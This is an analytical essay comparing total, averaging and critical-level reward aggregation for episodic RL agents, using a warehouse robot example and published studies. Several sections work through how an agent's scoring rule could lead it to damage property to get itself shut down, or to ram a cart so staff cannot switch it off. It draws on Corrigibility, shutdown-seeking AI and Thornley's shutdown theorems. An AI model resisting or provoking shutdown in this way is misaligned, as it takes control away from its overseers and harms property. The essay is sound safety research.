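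Their defence is hard to borrow mainly because they apply the rule to whole lives, subtracting c once per person. If someone with a lifetime welfare of 50 lives another mildly good year and reaches 51, the score rises by 1 whatever the critical level is. The threshold applies only to creating a new life, not to prolonging an existing one. When the rule is applied to time-steps instead, it subtracts c at every step, so an extra step that is mildly good, with welfare below c, lowers the score.

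A designer also needs a reason to want a positive critical level. Blackorby and colleagues want one because it avoids the repugnant conclusion. Setting c to zero would rule out every sadistic verdict, but it would also rank eighty-one tidying jobs above ten excellent deliveries.

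## When the average is a rate over repeated episodes

A designer can have a reason to set a positive critical level, unrelated to the repugnant conclusion, if the agent's time is scarce. Suppose the warehouse robot starts a new episode as soon as the last one ends, with ten new deliveries worth +8 each. Every step it spends tidying now delays the next delivery. Over a shift of 330 steps, the two endings compare as follows.

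| | Always ending A (crash) | Always ending B (tidying) |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per episode | 11 | 30 |
| Total per episode | 70 | 100 |
| Episodes in the shift | 30 | 11 |
| Total for the shift | 2,100 | 1,100 |
| Reward per step | 6.36 | 3.33 |

In a single episode with nothing after it, tidying yields 30 more than crashing. Over the shift, crashing yields 1,000 more, because it leaves time for 190 extra deliveries. Even the total rule ranks the crashing shift higher, and, as when a second robot took over the floor, the verdict isn't sadistic. (A robot that could simply stop after its deliveries would do better still, with 33 episodes and a total of 2,640.)

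*Optimal Nudging* (Uribe Muriel, Lozano and Anderson, 2015) gives a similar example. A game pays $1 for a win and costs $1 for a loss. A cautious strategy always wins but takes 100 moves, while a bold one wins 60% of the time and takes ten moves on average. The cautious strategy is better for a single game, but the bold one earns twice as much over a day of play because it averages two cents a move instead of one.

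The quantity to maximise in such cases is the expected total of an episode divided by its expected length. This can differ from the episodes' mean score under the averaging rule. Suppose half of all episodes last one step and earn 10, and the other half last nine steps and earn nothing. The mean of their scores is 5, but the agent earns an average of only 10 in every ten steps, a rate of 1. Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues (2026), in *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs*, give the example of a vehicle that travels two equal distances, the first at 20 km/h and the second at 40 km/h. Its average speed is about 26.7 km/h rather than 30 km/h, because it spends twice as long at the lower speed.

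### The rate as a critical level

Maximising this ratio turns out to be the same as applying a critical-level rule with a particular value of c. Let R be an episode's total reward and L its length. Both depend on the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. Let ρ be the highest value of E[R]/E[L] that any policy achieves. Then for every policy

E[R]/E[L] ≤ ρ

and only the best policies reach equality. Multiplying by E[L], which is positive, and rearranging gives

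E[R] − ρE[L] ≤ 0

The left side is the expected critical-level score with ρ as the critical level:

E[(r₁ − ρ) + (r₂ − ρ) + … + (r_L − ρ)] ≤ 0

Again, only the best policies reach equality. So the policies with the highest rate are exactly those that maximize the expected sum of r − ρ, and that maximum is zero. Uribe Muriel and colleagues prove a more general form, in which actions can have different costs, and describe ρ as a punishment for taking actions.

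The designer no longer has to guess c, because it follows from what the agent could earn with its time. The designer doesn't need to know ρ in advance either. Dinkelbach's method, a standard procedure, starts with a guess, finds the best policy at that critical level, replaces the guess with that policy's rate, and repeats. Suppose the robot must choose between the two endings and the first guess is 0. Tidying scores 100 and crashing scores 70, so the next critical level is tidying's rate, 3.33. At that level tidying scores 0 and crashing scores 33.3, so the critical level becomes crashing's rate, 6.36. Crashing then scores 0 and tidying scores −90.9. Crashing is still the better policy, so the rate doesn't change and the procedure stops.

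The equivalence holds only for the best policies, and the two rankings can order the others differently. If the robot can stop for free, ρ is 8. Three tidying jobs have a slightly higher rate than a crash (6.38 against 6.36), but subtracting 8 from every step gives them a total of −21 and the crash −18. A critical level of ρ can therefore rank a short bad ending above an alternative with a better rate when neither is the best option.

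Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, ran into a problem of this kind. They train a small language model to write machine-learning scripts, some of which take much longer to run than others. From each script's reward they subtract its running time multiplied by ρ, an estimated reward rate. A script that fails on its first line earns nothing and uses almost no time, so its net reward is close to zero. With the correct ρ, the best working script also has a net reward of zero on average, and every worse one has less. If the estimate is too high, failing at once can outrank even the best script. Their estimate leans high because they use the 95th percentile of the rates they sample. To stop the model from learning to fail quickly, they treat every failed script as if it had run for the full time limit and subtract a further 10.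 Within the same time budget, their method scored 19.2% higher on average than ordinary training across 22 tasks, leaving out the tasks with the largest and smallest improvements.

### The next episode sets the level

Averaging a single episode and maximising the rate over many both favour the robot's crash over tidying once there are at least four tidying jobs. Tidying loses under averaging because it dilutes the value of the ten deliveries the robot has already made, and under the rate because it delays the deliveries still to come.

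The two methods agree only because every episode in the example has the same opening. Suppose the first ten deliveries were worth +2 and all later ones will be worth +8. Averaging over the current episode ranks tidying above crashing, although crashing would get the robot to the better deliveries sooner. If the first ten were worth +8 and all later ones will be worth +2, averaging ranks crashing above tidying. But the best rate from then on is 1.33, which the robot gets by tidying. With that rate as the critical level, crashing lowers the total by 11.3 and tidying lowers it by 6.7.

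This answers Parfit's objection about the ancient Egyptians, at least for agents whose episodes repeat. Past steps matter only as evidence about future ones. When the robot averaged over its remaining steps, it abandoned its plan after the ninth delivery. It now has no reason to do so, because ρ stays the same throughout the episode.

The level can also be negative. If every episode began with the robot jammed against its pallet, the best rate would be −2.33, from limping back to the charger each time. Over 330 steps, returning to the charger totals −770, while making the urgent delivery totals −1,200. The delivery is a good step, but it makes the next jam come sooner. Averaging's odd preference for twenty bad steps over one very good one is correct here, because it reduces the time the robot spends jammed.

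Adding a constant to every reward can change how single episodes rank. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) note in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* that it does not have this effect in a task that never ends. There, ρ rises by the same constant, so r − ρ doesn't change. If we subtracted 20 from every reward in the robot's shift, each delivery, crash and tidying job would have a negative reward, but crashing would still come out 1,000 ahead. A rate therefore needs no neutral level, and the defence of the crash doesn't depend on which steps are good and which are bad.

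### Learning from differences

Average-reward reinforcement learning uses the same subtraction to train agents on tasks that never end. Adding up rewards forever would usually give an infinite total, so the aim is the highest long-run reward per step. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of an action as the expected sum of r − ρ from that action onwards, where ρ is the rate of the agent's current policy. Researchers call these methods "differential" because of this difference between the reward and the average (*A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

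For a robot that always crashes, each delivery is worth 1.64 more than the rate, so ten deliveries produce a surplus of 16.4. The crash falls short of the rate by 16.4, which cancels the surplus, and the next episode starts from zero. Twenty tidying jobs would fall short by 107.3 in total.

An agent usually has to learn ρ while it learns what to do. In R-learning, which Anton Schwartz introduced in 1993, the agent keeps a running estimate of the rate and judges each action by its reward minus that estimate, plus the value of the situation the action leads to. A later algorithm called SMART handles actions of different durations by multiplying the estimated rate by the time each action takes.

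These methods apply to a task with endings if each ending leads back to a start. *Deep SPI* (2025) defines an episodic task as a process that is certain to keep returning to its initial state, but notes that learning algorithms often stop adding up rewards when an episode ends. The same task can therefore be treated as one long run or as many separate ones, and in the robot's case that choice determines whether crashing or tidying ranks higher.

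### When a forager should leave

Ecologists arrived at the same rule by studying how animals look for food. In 1976 Eric Charnov considered an animal that feeds in patches, such as bushes with berries, and must travel between them. The longer it stays in a patch, the more slowly it finds food. Under his marginal value theorem, the animal should leave when its intake rate there falls to the average rate for the whole habitat, including travel time.

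Suppose successive harvests from a bush yield 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, each harvest takes one step, and travelling to the next bush takes four. Leaving after three harvests gives 24 in seven steps, or 3.43 per step. Leaving after four gives 3.5, and staying for all five gives 3.33. The animal should leave after the fourth harvest, because the fifth would yield only 2, less than the average of 3.5 per step. If travel took twelve steps, the best rate would be about 1.76, so the fifth harvest would be worth taking.

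*Disentangling the roles of dopamine and noradrenaline in the exploration-exploitation tradeoff* applies this step-by-step version to people picking apples, who should switch trees when the next harvest is likely to yield less than the average reward per step multiplied by the time a harvest takes. *Dissociating the relationship between time perception and decisions to delay gratification* points out that a forager has to learn from experience what its time is worth. It also cites evidence that humans, monkeys, seals and plants behave as the theorem predicts.

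Charnov's forager gives up mildly good steps to reach better ones sooner, which seems the most reasonable part of the robot's choice. But the forager doesn't have to do anything harmful to leave. If the journey used up 10 units of its energy, its choice would have the same structure as the robot's.

### The freed time has to be used

Crashing instead of tidying lowers the robot's total for the episode by 30 and frees nineteen steps. For the crash to be worthwhile, those steps must be worth more than 30/19, or about 1.58, each on average. This is also the critical level above which the crash outranked the tidying in a single episode. The robot would need to make at least four more deliveries in the freed steps.

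The robot may run out of batches. Suppose the warehouse has only eleven batches of deliveries for the whole shift. Crashing after each batch then yields 770, while tidying yields 1,100. The crashes free 209 steps, but the robot has no use for them. Batches are the scarce resource in this case, so the sensible target is the total per batch.

Resetting a real robot also takes time during which it can't act, as Farrahi and Mahmood (2025) point out in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*. If each crash requires ten steps of repairs and tidying requires none, the crashing robot earns 70 in 21 steps, which is the same rate as tidying. If repairs take longer, tidying earns the higher rate.

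A second robot could use the freed time, as in the earlier example, but it must work for the same warehouse. If the floor passes to another company, the warehouse still suffers the crash but gains nothing from the freed time. An agent can also act on an outdated estimate of what its time is worth. Shtossel and colleagues criticise SMART for estimating ρ from its entire history, which makes the estimate unreliable when rewards or durations change. If the value of deliveries dropped from +8 to +1, crashing would yield nothing per episode and tidying would yield 30. A robot that still subtracted 6.36 from every step would keep crashing.

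### Thirty crashes in place of none

The defence also relies on −10 being the right value for a crash. If the true value is 33 lower, the robot's score for a single episode overstates what it achieved by 33. Over the shift, this error occurs thirty times and adds up to 990, almost the whole advantage of crashing. If a crash is really worth less than about −43.3, tidying gives the higher total.

Farrahi and Mahmood found a case in which the reward hardly reflected the harm. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot meant to hop forward. It receives a reward for its speed and +1 for every step on which it doesn't fall, minus a small penalty for effort. When they trained it on a continuing version of the task, where each fall led straight to a new start, its average reward was higher in most runs than with ordinary episodic training. But its total reward between resets was below 1,000, roughly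 what it would have received for standing still. The average reward is highest if the robot dives forward, falls and starts again, because diving is faster than hopping. Farrahi and Mahmood call the reward function faulty. After they removed the constant +1 and subtracted 500 for each fall, the continuing version learned to hop as well as the episodic one.

Wan and colleagues defend letting a robot learn when to fall, since it may get more reward after a reset than it would by always avoiding falls. They trained four algorithms on five simulated robots, with a penalty of 10 per reset, and usually found both higher reward rates and more resets than with episodic training. In one case, a humanoid got a reward of 8.01 per step instead of 6.16 but needed about 164 resets in 10,000 steps instead of one or two.

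Most of those resets may have been unnecessary. When Wan and colleagues trained the same algorithm on the humanoid with a reset cost of 1, it used about 215 resets in 10,000 steps and earned 7.64 per step before the cost. With a reset cost of 100, it used about two and earned 7.61. On a four-legged robot, however, the higher cost reduced the reward rate for three of the four algorithms, in one case from 7.13 to 4.60.

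## Which endings an agent would choose

An agent's choice depends on both the ranking and the options available. The table below assumes that the robot takes the highest-scoring option available, that no further episodes follow, and that the critical level is 2. The good opening is the ten deliveries at +8, and the bad opening is the ten steps at −5 spent jammed against a pallet. Docking is an orderly stop that takes three neutral steps. Each cell lists the scores in the order of the options, followed by the robot's choice.

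| Opening | Options | Total rule | Averaging rule | Critical-level rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Stop, crash, tidy | 80, 70, 100: tidies | 8, 6.36, 3.33: stops | 60, 48, 40: stops |
| Good | Dock, crash, tidy | 80, 70, 100: tidies | 6.15, 6.36, 3.33: crashes | 54, 48, 40: docks |
| Good | Crash, tidy | 70, 100: tidies | 6.36, 3.33: crashes | 48, 40: crashes |
| Bad | Stop, limp to charger | −50, −70: stops | −5, −2.33: limps | −70, −130: stops |

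### Quitting while ahead

In the first row the robot has a free stop, meaning it can end the episode without taking another step. Crashing and tidying both lower the score under averaging and the critical-level rule, so the robot stops. Different numbers would not make it crash, because bad steps after a good opening lower the score under both rules. Both rules still rank the crash above the tidying, but this no longer affects what the robot does.

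It does lose the tidying, and under averaging it can lose much more. A robot with a free stop carries on only if the steps ahead are worth more, on average, than its rule's break-even level, which is 2 under the critical-level rule and the mean of its own record under averaging. After ten deliveries at +8, an averaging robot would turn down the forty-six further deliveries at +6, although they are worth 276 in total. If the first of the ten were worth +9 and the rest +8, it would stop after the first, because a second would lower its average to 8.5. Under the critical-level rule, it would make all ten.

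Mathematicians have studied this kind of quitting since the 1960s, when Yuan-Shih Chow and Herbert Robbins introduced a game with a fair coin. The player tosses the coin as often as she likes, and her payoff is the fraction of tosses that have landed heads when she stops. If heads is a step worth 1 and tails a step worth 0, this is the averaging rule with a free stop. She should stop if the first toss is heads, because no fraction can exceed 100%, as Medina and Zeilberger (2009) point out in *An Experimental Mathematics Perspective on the Old, and still Open, Question*.

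Later decisions are harder. *Exact Solution to the Chow-Robbins Game for almost all n* (2022) recounts that Chow and Robbins proved that the best strategy is to stop once heads outnumber tails by a certain margin, and that this margin never shrinks as the game goes on. They gave no formula for the margin. The game has no last toss to reason backwards from, so it is difficult to prove that stopping is right. Häggström and Wästlund (2012), in *Rigorous computer analysis of the Chow-Robbins game*, did so by calculating an upper limit on what a player who could foresee every toss would receive. They confirmed that the player should stop with 5 heads and 3 tails but go on with 6 heads and 4 tails. After 100 tosses, 54 heads are enough to stop.

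The best strategy yields an expected share of heads of about 0.793. *Estimating π with a Coin* (Propp 2026) shows that a much simpler strategy, stopping as soon as heads outnumber tails, yields π/4, or about 0.785. Half of the runs end after one toss with a share of 1, and the rest end with a share somewhat above one half.

The coin is still fair, and if the player pooled the tosses from many runs, about half would be heads. Her average looks better because a run that stops after one head counts as much as a run that took a thousand tosses to recover from a bad start. Under the critical-level rule with c at one half, heads would count for +0.5 and tails for −0.5. With any fixed limit on the number of tosses, no stopping strategy would then have an expected score above zero. If her score were the total number of heads, she would never have a reason to stop.

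The game also shows that an averaging agent may take a step that it expects to lower its average. With 2 heads and 1 tail, the share of heads is 0.667, and one more toss makes it 0.75 or 0.5, which is 0.625 on average. But Medina and Zeilberger found that a player who continues can expect a final share above 0.6693, contrary to an earlier published claim. If the next toss is heads, she can stop there, and if it is tails, she can keep tossing until the share recovers. The robot in the table can't gain by reacting to results in this way, because it already knows what every step will be worth.

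### When stopping takes time

Docking has the same total as stopping at once, because its three steps are each worth zero. Under averaging, those steps lower the score to 80/13, or about 6.15, slightly below the score for crashing. The critical-level rule subtracts 2 for each of them, so docking still scores higher than crashing. With six docking steps, docking and crashing would tie at 48, and with seven the robot would crash rather than dock.

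An orderly stop often takes longer than an abrupt one. A robot may have to put down its load and clear the aisle, and a program may have to save its work. Averaging and the critical-level rule both count this time against the orderly stop, even if nothing bad happens during it. A designer who provides a safe way to end an episode therefore has to make it quick or exclude its steps from the score.

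In the third row, the robot has no option to stop, and under both the averaging and critical-level rules it crashes instead of doing twenty harmless and mildly useful jobs. Under the total rule, it would do the jobs.

### Doing damage to be switched off

Suppose the robot can't end the episode itself, and the warehouse staff switch it off only when it hits something. If it hits nothing, it will tidy for twenty steps. The robot's options are again those in the third row, so averaging and the critical-level rule both rank hitting the shelf above tidying.

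Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, describe this problem for an agent with a shutdown button. In their model, the agent acts once, the programmers then press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. If they press it, the agent receives a fixed payoff, S, for shutting down and a lower one for carrying on, so it shuts down. If they leave it alone, the agent receives the value of whatever it was doing, V. Now suppose that some action makes a press more likely by δ, but reduces V by a cost, χ. If q is the probability that nobody presses the button even so, the agent prefers this action when

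δ(S − V) > qχ

For any given δ, q and χ, a high enough S satisfies this condition. Soares and colleagues add that an agent unable to press its own button might then deliberately do harm to get the programmers to press it. They find this especially troubling because the button is meant to let people stop a misbehaving agent.

The robot's case differs slightly because the crash counts against it whether or not the staff respond. If they switch it off after a crash with probability p, and otherwise leave it to do all twenty jobs, the two rules give different thresholds for crashing. Under the critical-level rule, the crash lowers the score by 12, but being switched off avoids the 20 points that tidying would take off, so crashing is the better gamble if p is above 0.6. Under averaging, tidying without crashing gives an average of 3.33. Crashing gives 6.36 if the staff switch the robot off and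 2.90 if they don't, so a one-in-eight chance of being switched off is enough to make crashing the better gamble.

Overlooking minor collisions helps only if the damage that would make the staff act is worse than the robot is willing to do. With twenty tidying jobs ahead, the critical-level robot would do any damage less bad than −18, and the averaging robot any damage less bad than −43.3. With 500 jobs ahead, the limits are −498 and about −67. Each further job makes the critical-level robot willing to do one more unit of damage, but the averaging robot's limit for this opening never reaches −69, however many jobs are ahead.

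The total rule gives the robot no reason to provoke its overseers here, because the robot would suffer the damage and also lose the tidying. This result depends on the tidying being good. If the robot faced twenty steps at −1 and could avoid them only by a crash that gave it one step at −10, even the total rule would favour the crash. That ranking is not sadistic, since every option is bad and the crash is the least bad.

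### Shutdown-seeking AI

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down, which would give them a reason to end their episodes on purpose. Such a system would press its off button as soon as it could, so the designers would keep the button out of reach until the system had done useful work. They might lock the button in a safe, for example, and offer access in exchange for completed tasks. If the system became able to hack, it would break into the safe and shut itself down rather than use the skill against anyone, so its goal would act as a tripwire for dangerous abilities.

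The robot that follows a critical-level rule would choose to continue for as long as it can find work worth more than 2 per step, and to end the episode once only tidying is left. Goldstein and Robinson's system would choose to end from the beginning, and it is useful only because it has no free stop. Adding a free stop keeps the robot from crashing, but it would make their system worthless.

Goldstein and Robinson therefore have to answer the objection from *Corrigibility* that a system that wants to be switched off may misbehave until someone does it. Switching off a misbehaving system usually deprives it of something it wants, but here it would be a reward. They divide the objection into two worries, that the misbehaviour may hurt people and that people may switch the system off so often that it gets little done. Their example is a system that is supposed to make cute pictures of animals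 but makes disturbing ones instead.

In an earlier online draft, Goldstein and Robinson answered that manipulation would do no significant harm, because the system would only shut down and its developers could start again with another. This overlooks any harm the system does to get shut down, such as the damage to a shelf that a robot hits in order to be switched off. Their answer in the published paper is better. They treat the misbehaviour as a sign that the designers have built the environment badly, and argue that a system that wants to shut down lets the designers discover this safely. The designers can then change the next version so that it gains less by misbehaving than by doing its job. To defeat the proposal, a critic would have to show that no environment could achieve this. Goldstein and Robinson doubt that anyone could easily show this, although they leave the possibility open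 for superintelligent systems.

One change they suggest is a slow shutdown, in which the system first loses nearly all its computing power and then stays on for a while, unable to do more harm or speed up the shutdown. Suppose that after a crash the staff leave the robot switched on but immobile for some number of neutral steps. Under the critical-level rule each of these steps lowers the score by 2, so four make the crash score the same as tidying and five make tidying the better choice. Under averaging it takes eleven. The delay has to grow with the amount of work the robot would avoid by crashing, and with 500 jobs ahead the critical-level rule would require 245 immobile steps. The delay also has to count as part of the episode, because a slow shutdown has no effect on the scores if the designer stops counting steps when the robot hits the shelf.

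Another idea, in a footnote to the draft, is to give the system two buttons, one for a "happy" shutdown that it seeks and one for a "sad" shutdown that it avoids. Its overseers could threaten to press the second if it misbehaved. For the robot, this amounts to a further penalty for ending the run with a crash. The penalty would have to exceed 8 under the critical-level rule and 33.3 under averaging.

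These repairs can work if the first failure is small enough to learn from. A warehouse can recover from one broken shelf while its engineers find the right delay or penalty. But under the critical-level rule, a long enough stretch of mildly good steps can outweigh any amount of damage, and Goldstein and Robinson mention that a system with access to a bomb might destroy itself along with a large part of the population. The designers of such a powerful system would have to get the environment right before the first run.

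Goldstein and Robinson also accept that a system that often gets itself switched off is less useful, which may tempt some firms to build more dangerous systems. They suggest using shutdown-seeking systems to test the development process and then deploying systems with other goals, but the deployed systems would lack the tripwire.

### When the length is uncertain

So far, the robot has known exactly how long the tidying would last. Under the critical-level rule, it needs to know only the expected number of jobs. Each job lowers the score by the same amount, and twelve jobs tie with the crash, so the robot chooses the crash if it expects more than twelve.

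Overseers can use this to reduce what the robot could gain by misbehaving, by shutting it down often for reasons unrelated to misbehaviour. If a routine check has a one in ten chance of ending the run after each job, the robot expects to do ten jobs, and it tidies. If the chance is one in twenty, it expects to do twenty jobs, and it crashes.

Averaging is less simple, because the first few jobs lower the average more than later ones do. Four jobs for certain bring it to 6, below the 6.36 for crashing, so the robot crashes. If the run is instead equally likely to end at once or after eight jobs, the expected number of jobs is still four, but the expected score is halfway between 8 and 4.89, or 6.44, and the robot tidies. Uncertainty about length therefore makes an averaging robot with a good record somewhat less inclined to crash. In the example with routine checks, the effect is too small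 to change the robot's choice. Even with one chance in ten that the run ends after each job, the expected average is only about 5.1, and the robot crashes.

(An agent of the kind that Thornley (2025) describes in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* would ignore the probabilities of different lengths altogether.)

### Prolonging a bad run

After the bad opening, the robot can stop without penalty. Under the averaging rule, it returns to the charger instead, because the steps back, at −1 each, raise its average so far. It stops under the other two rules.

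An averaging robot would keep going after it reached the charger. After 200 steps at −1, its total would have fallen from −50 to −250, but its average would have risen to −1.19. Each further step at −1 would bring the average closer to −1 without reaching it, so stopping is never best while more such steps are available. Similarly, Häggström and Wästlund note that the coin player should never stop unless heads outnumber tails, because she can always bring the share of heads back up to one half by continuing to toss.

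If the staff try to switch the robot off, it has a reason to stop them. Suppose it can block the switch by ramming a cart, which takes one bad step, and can then limp for twenty steps. Each limping step is 4 above the opening's average of −5, which gives a surplus of 80, so resisting raises the episode's average as long as the ramming step is above −85. If that step is −80, the episode's total is −150 instead of −50, but its average is −4.84 instead of −5.

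After a good opening, the robot takes a harmful exit only if a harmless one is missing or slow. A designer can prevent this by supplying a quick, harmless stop, though the robot will then sometimes quit early. After a bad opening, the robot declines the quick stop it already has, so the designer would have to change the scoring or make sure that the robot cannot interfere with the switch.

The total rule and the critical-level rule do not guarantee that a robot will let people switch it off, either. After the good opening, a robot that follows the total rule loses 20 if the staff stop it before it tidies. Ramming the cart at −10 and then tidying gives it 90, which is better than 80. Under the critical-level rule, it would do the same to protect three more deliveries at +8. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves theorems suggesting that this is common. Agents that meet some innocuous-seeming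 conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do so. Thornley's later paper explains that one of these conditions concerns agents that lack a preference between a short trajectory and a long one. Slightly improving either trajectory must make the agent prefer it. All three rules meet this condition because they give every trajectory a single number and exact ties are rare.

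Under the total rule, the robot resists only if the good steps it gains outweigh the harm it does. Under the critical-level rule, those steps must also make up for the critical level subtracted for each added step. Under averaging, the robot can ram the cart to keep going even if all the steps it gains are bad.

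## What trained systems have done under step costs and length averaging

So far, the robot has always picked the option that scored highest. A trained agent may not, because it learns only from the episodes it happens to try. Researchers have trained many agents with a cost on every step, and many language models with a score divided by the length of the answer. Some of these systems ended episodes early or stretched out bad ones, much as one would expect from the two rules.

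### A wolf, a rock and a grid

*The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, describes a game that went viral on the Chinese web. Its designers trained a simulated wolf to hunt sheep. The wolf gained 10 points for a catch, lost 1 for running into a rock, and lost 0.1 for every second it took. After 20,000 rounds of training, the designers found that the wolf was getting worse at catching sheep and had learned to end its life by running into a rock.

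A failed chase of ten seconds costs as much as hitting the rock, and a longer one costs more. (If the wolf needs a few seconds to reach the rock, those are added to the ten.) A wolf with a chance p of making a catch at the end of a T-second chase can expect a score of 10p − 0.1T. That is better than −1 only if

p > (T − 10)/100

A 20-second chase is worthwhile for the wolf only if its chance of success is better than one in ten, and a 60-second chase only if the chance is better than even. If the catch were certain, a chase of up to 110 seconds would be worthwhile.

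The rock was therefore the better option under this scoring only for a wolf that hunted badly. This fits the account of one of the designers, known as Sdust, who blamed the behaviour mainly on too little training. With more rounds, the wolf learned to catch sheep.

The time penalty works like a critical level of 0.1 per second. If a second of running is neutral in itself, a fruitless chase scores 0 under the total rule, and the rock ranks higher only because of the penalty. This is close to a sadistic verdict but isn't one, because a fruitless chase contains no good steps. The wolf was choosing between a bad step and a long run of neutral ones.

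More training does not always help, because a losing exit can be the best choice. Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* uses a grid of four squares by three, with one square blocked, a winning exit worth +1 and a losing exit worth −1. One square is next to the losing exit and two moves from the winning one. If every move went as intended, the winning exit would be worth 2 more but take one extra step, so an agent on that square should take the losing exit once the step cost exceeds 2. In the textbook's version, the agent slips sideways on one move in five, which lengthens the average route to the winning exit and sometimes sends the agent through the losing exit anyway. Accounting for slips lowers the threshold to about 1.65 per step.

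Above that cost, the losing exit is the best choice even for an agent that knows the grid perfectly, so more training would only make the agent take it more reliably. If moves never slip and the winning exit is d steps further away than the losing one, the agent should lose on purpose once the step cost exceeds 2/d. When d is 20, a step cost just above the wolf's 0.1 is enough.

### Crashing or staying parked

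Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, looked for a similar fault in published research. They reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train simulated cars and examined ten of the reward functions in detail, mostly with help from their creators. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the scores of a car that drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination and a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher.

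The appendices, which break each score into its parts, support step costs as the explanation for only one of the seven, even though a parked car uses up the whole time limit. The table below shows what happens in three of the nine cases without the penalty that builds up while the car stands still.

| Task | Penalty that builds up with time | Crash | Parked | Crash, penalty removed | Parked, penalty removed |
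|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | 0.1 every tenth of a second | 601.5 | −50 | 614 | 0 |
| Town route | Shortfall from a target speed, every second | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 174.8 | about 2,290 |
| Intersection | 0.01 every fifth of a second | −10.1 | −1 | −10 | 0 |

On the roundabout, the step cost makes little difference. The car collects 625 points for its speed before it crashes and loses only 10 for the collision. Four of the other five rewards in the group of seven are also for speed, and the fifth is for distance covered. Under the fifth, half a kilometre of driving earns 500 points, while a crash loses 0.00002. One of the seven comes from a racing game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be judged by the standards of real roads. These designers set the crash penalty far too low. The total rule then ranks the crash above staying parked because the car earned so many points before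 it crashed, which is a different fault from a sadistic verdict.

The town route, from a 2020 paper by Wang and colleagues, is the exception. A parked car loses 16.67 points per second for falling short of its target speed, and the time limit is six minutes. Without that penalty, parking would easily outscore crashing, because the reward also gives a car points for keeping its distance from other vehicles. A car that runs out of time loses 50 points, the same as for a collision. Even here, the speed penalty applies only to slow driving, whereas a critical level applies equally to every step.

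The intersection reward is one of the two that ranked staying parked above crashing, and both include a flat cost per step. It ranks them this way because its step cost is small relative to its collision penalty of 10. The parked car's episode lasts 100 steps and the crashing car's only ten, so crashing would rank higher if each step cost more than about 0.11, eleven times the actual figure. Another version of the task allows 60 seconds instead of 20, which would lower the threshold to about 0.034. Extending a time limit without changing anything else can therefore reverse the ranking.

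A reward that avoids this mistake can still be unsafe. Knox and colleagues also calculated the crash rate above which each reward would favour leaving the car parked. For the intersection reward, that rate was one collision every 0.11 kilometres. By their estimate, the rate for all nine rewards was at least as high as that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver.

These findings are about the rewards and don't show that the trained cars learned to crash. All seven rewards scored reaching the destination above crashing, so a car that could drive well would have lowered its score by crashing. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers. They suspect that designers would have caught any such loophole while adjusting their rewards by trial and error, a method used by all eight groups that described their design process.

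One defence of low crash penalties is that a high one would teach a car that still drives badly to stay still, a form of quitting early that would prevent it from ever learning to drive. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a car that already drives fairly well, or begin training with a low penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. The wolf might likewise have done better if its designers had introduced the time penalty only after it had learned to hunt.

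### When the sign of the reward decides

A system can also acquire a step cost that nobody wrote down. In imitation learning, an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of a hand-written reward. One popular method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a second network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability D that a given step came from the expert. The agent receives a reward for steps that the discriminator classifies as the expert's.

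Programmers commonly turn D into a reward in one of two ways. The first, −log(1 − D), is never negative, and the second, log D, is never positive. Both reward the agent for resembling the expert, but Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that the steps after an episode ends implicitly count as zero. Like the agents that Martin and colleagues described, an imitator therefore has a reason to prolong the episode under the first formula and to end it under the second.

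Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the first case with an expert who reaches the goal in two steps, passing through one intermediate position. An imitator could step to the intermediate position, return to the start and then follow the expert's route. It gets almost no reward for the step back, which the expert never takes, but it collects the reward for the first step twice. With the paper's example values and a discount of 1% per step, the detour scores about 1.06 and the expert's route about 0.77.

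This tendency to prolong an episode is called survival bias, and it can look like skill. Kostrikov and colleagues trained the one-legged Hopper robot with an untrained discriminator that always output 0.5. The robot earned around 1,000 per episode, about a third of the expert's score. It had seen no demonstrations but did better than agents trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A constant positive reward is enough to teach a robot to stay upright. The same reward formula failed completely on a task where a robot arm had to reach a block quickly, even with 600 human demonstrations.

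The opposite tendency, termination bias, is closer to the warehouse robot's crash. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, tested it in small grid worlds where an episode can end in more than one way. In the first, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In the second, the agent should open a red door and then a blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode whether or not the red one is open. In the third, the agent has to cross a room to a goal without touching lava, and reaching either ends the episode. The table shows the share of 60 test runs in which the agent succeeded.

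| Reward | Four doors | Red, then blue | Lava room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive, discriminator trained | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always negative, discriminator untrained | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Always negative, discriminator trained | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Learned value for ending | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Positive or negative, discriminator trained | 97% | 91% | 97% |

In the second row, the agent receives the same negative reward at every step whatever it does, so it can improve its score only by finishing sooner. With four doors, Jena and colleagues report that it goes to the nearest one, which would be the red one a quarter of the time. They give a success rate of 25% in their text and 38% in their table. With two doors, the quickest way to finish is to open the blue one immediately, and the agent never succeeded.

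A trained discriminator removes most of these failures. They are the clearest examples here of trained agents taking a wrong exit because each step is penalized, but they do not show an agent accepting harm in order to leave. The constant reward in the second row gives a step into lava the same value as any other step, so the lava is bad only to the designer. By contrast, the warehouse robot's scoring rule includes the full −10 for a crash and still ranks crashing above tidying.

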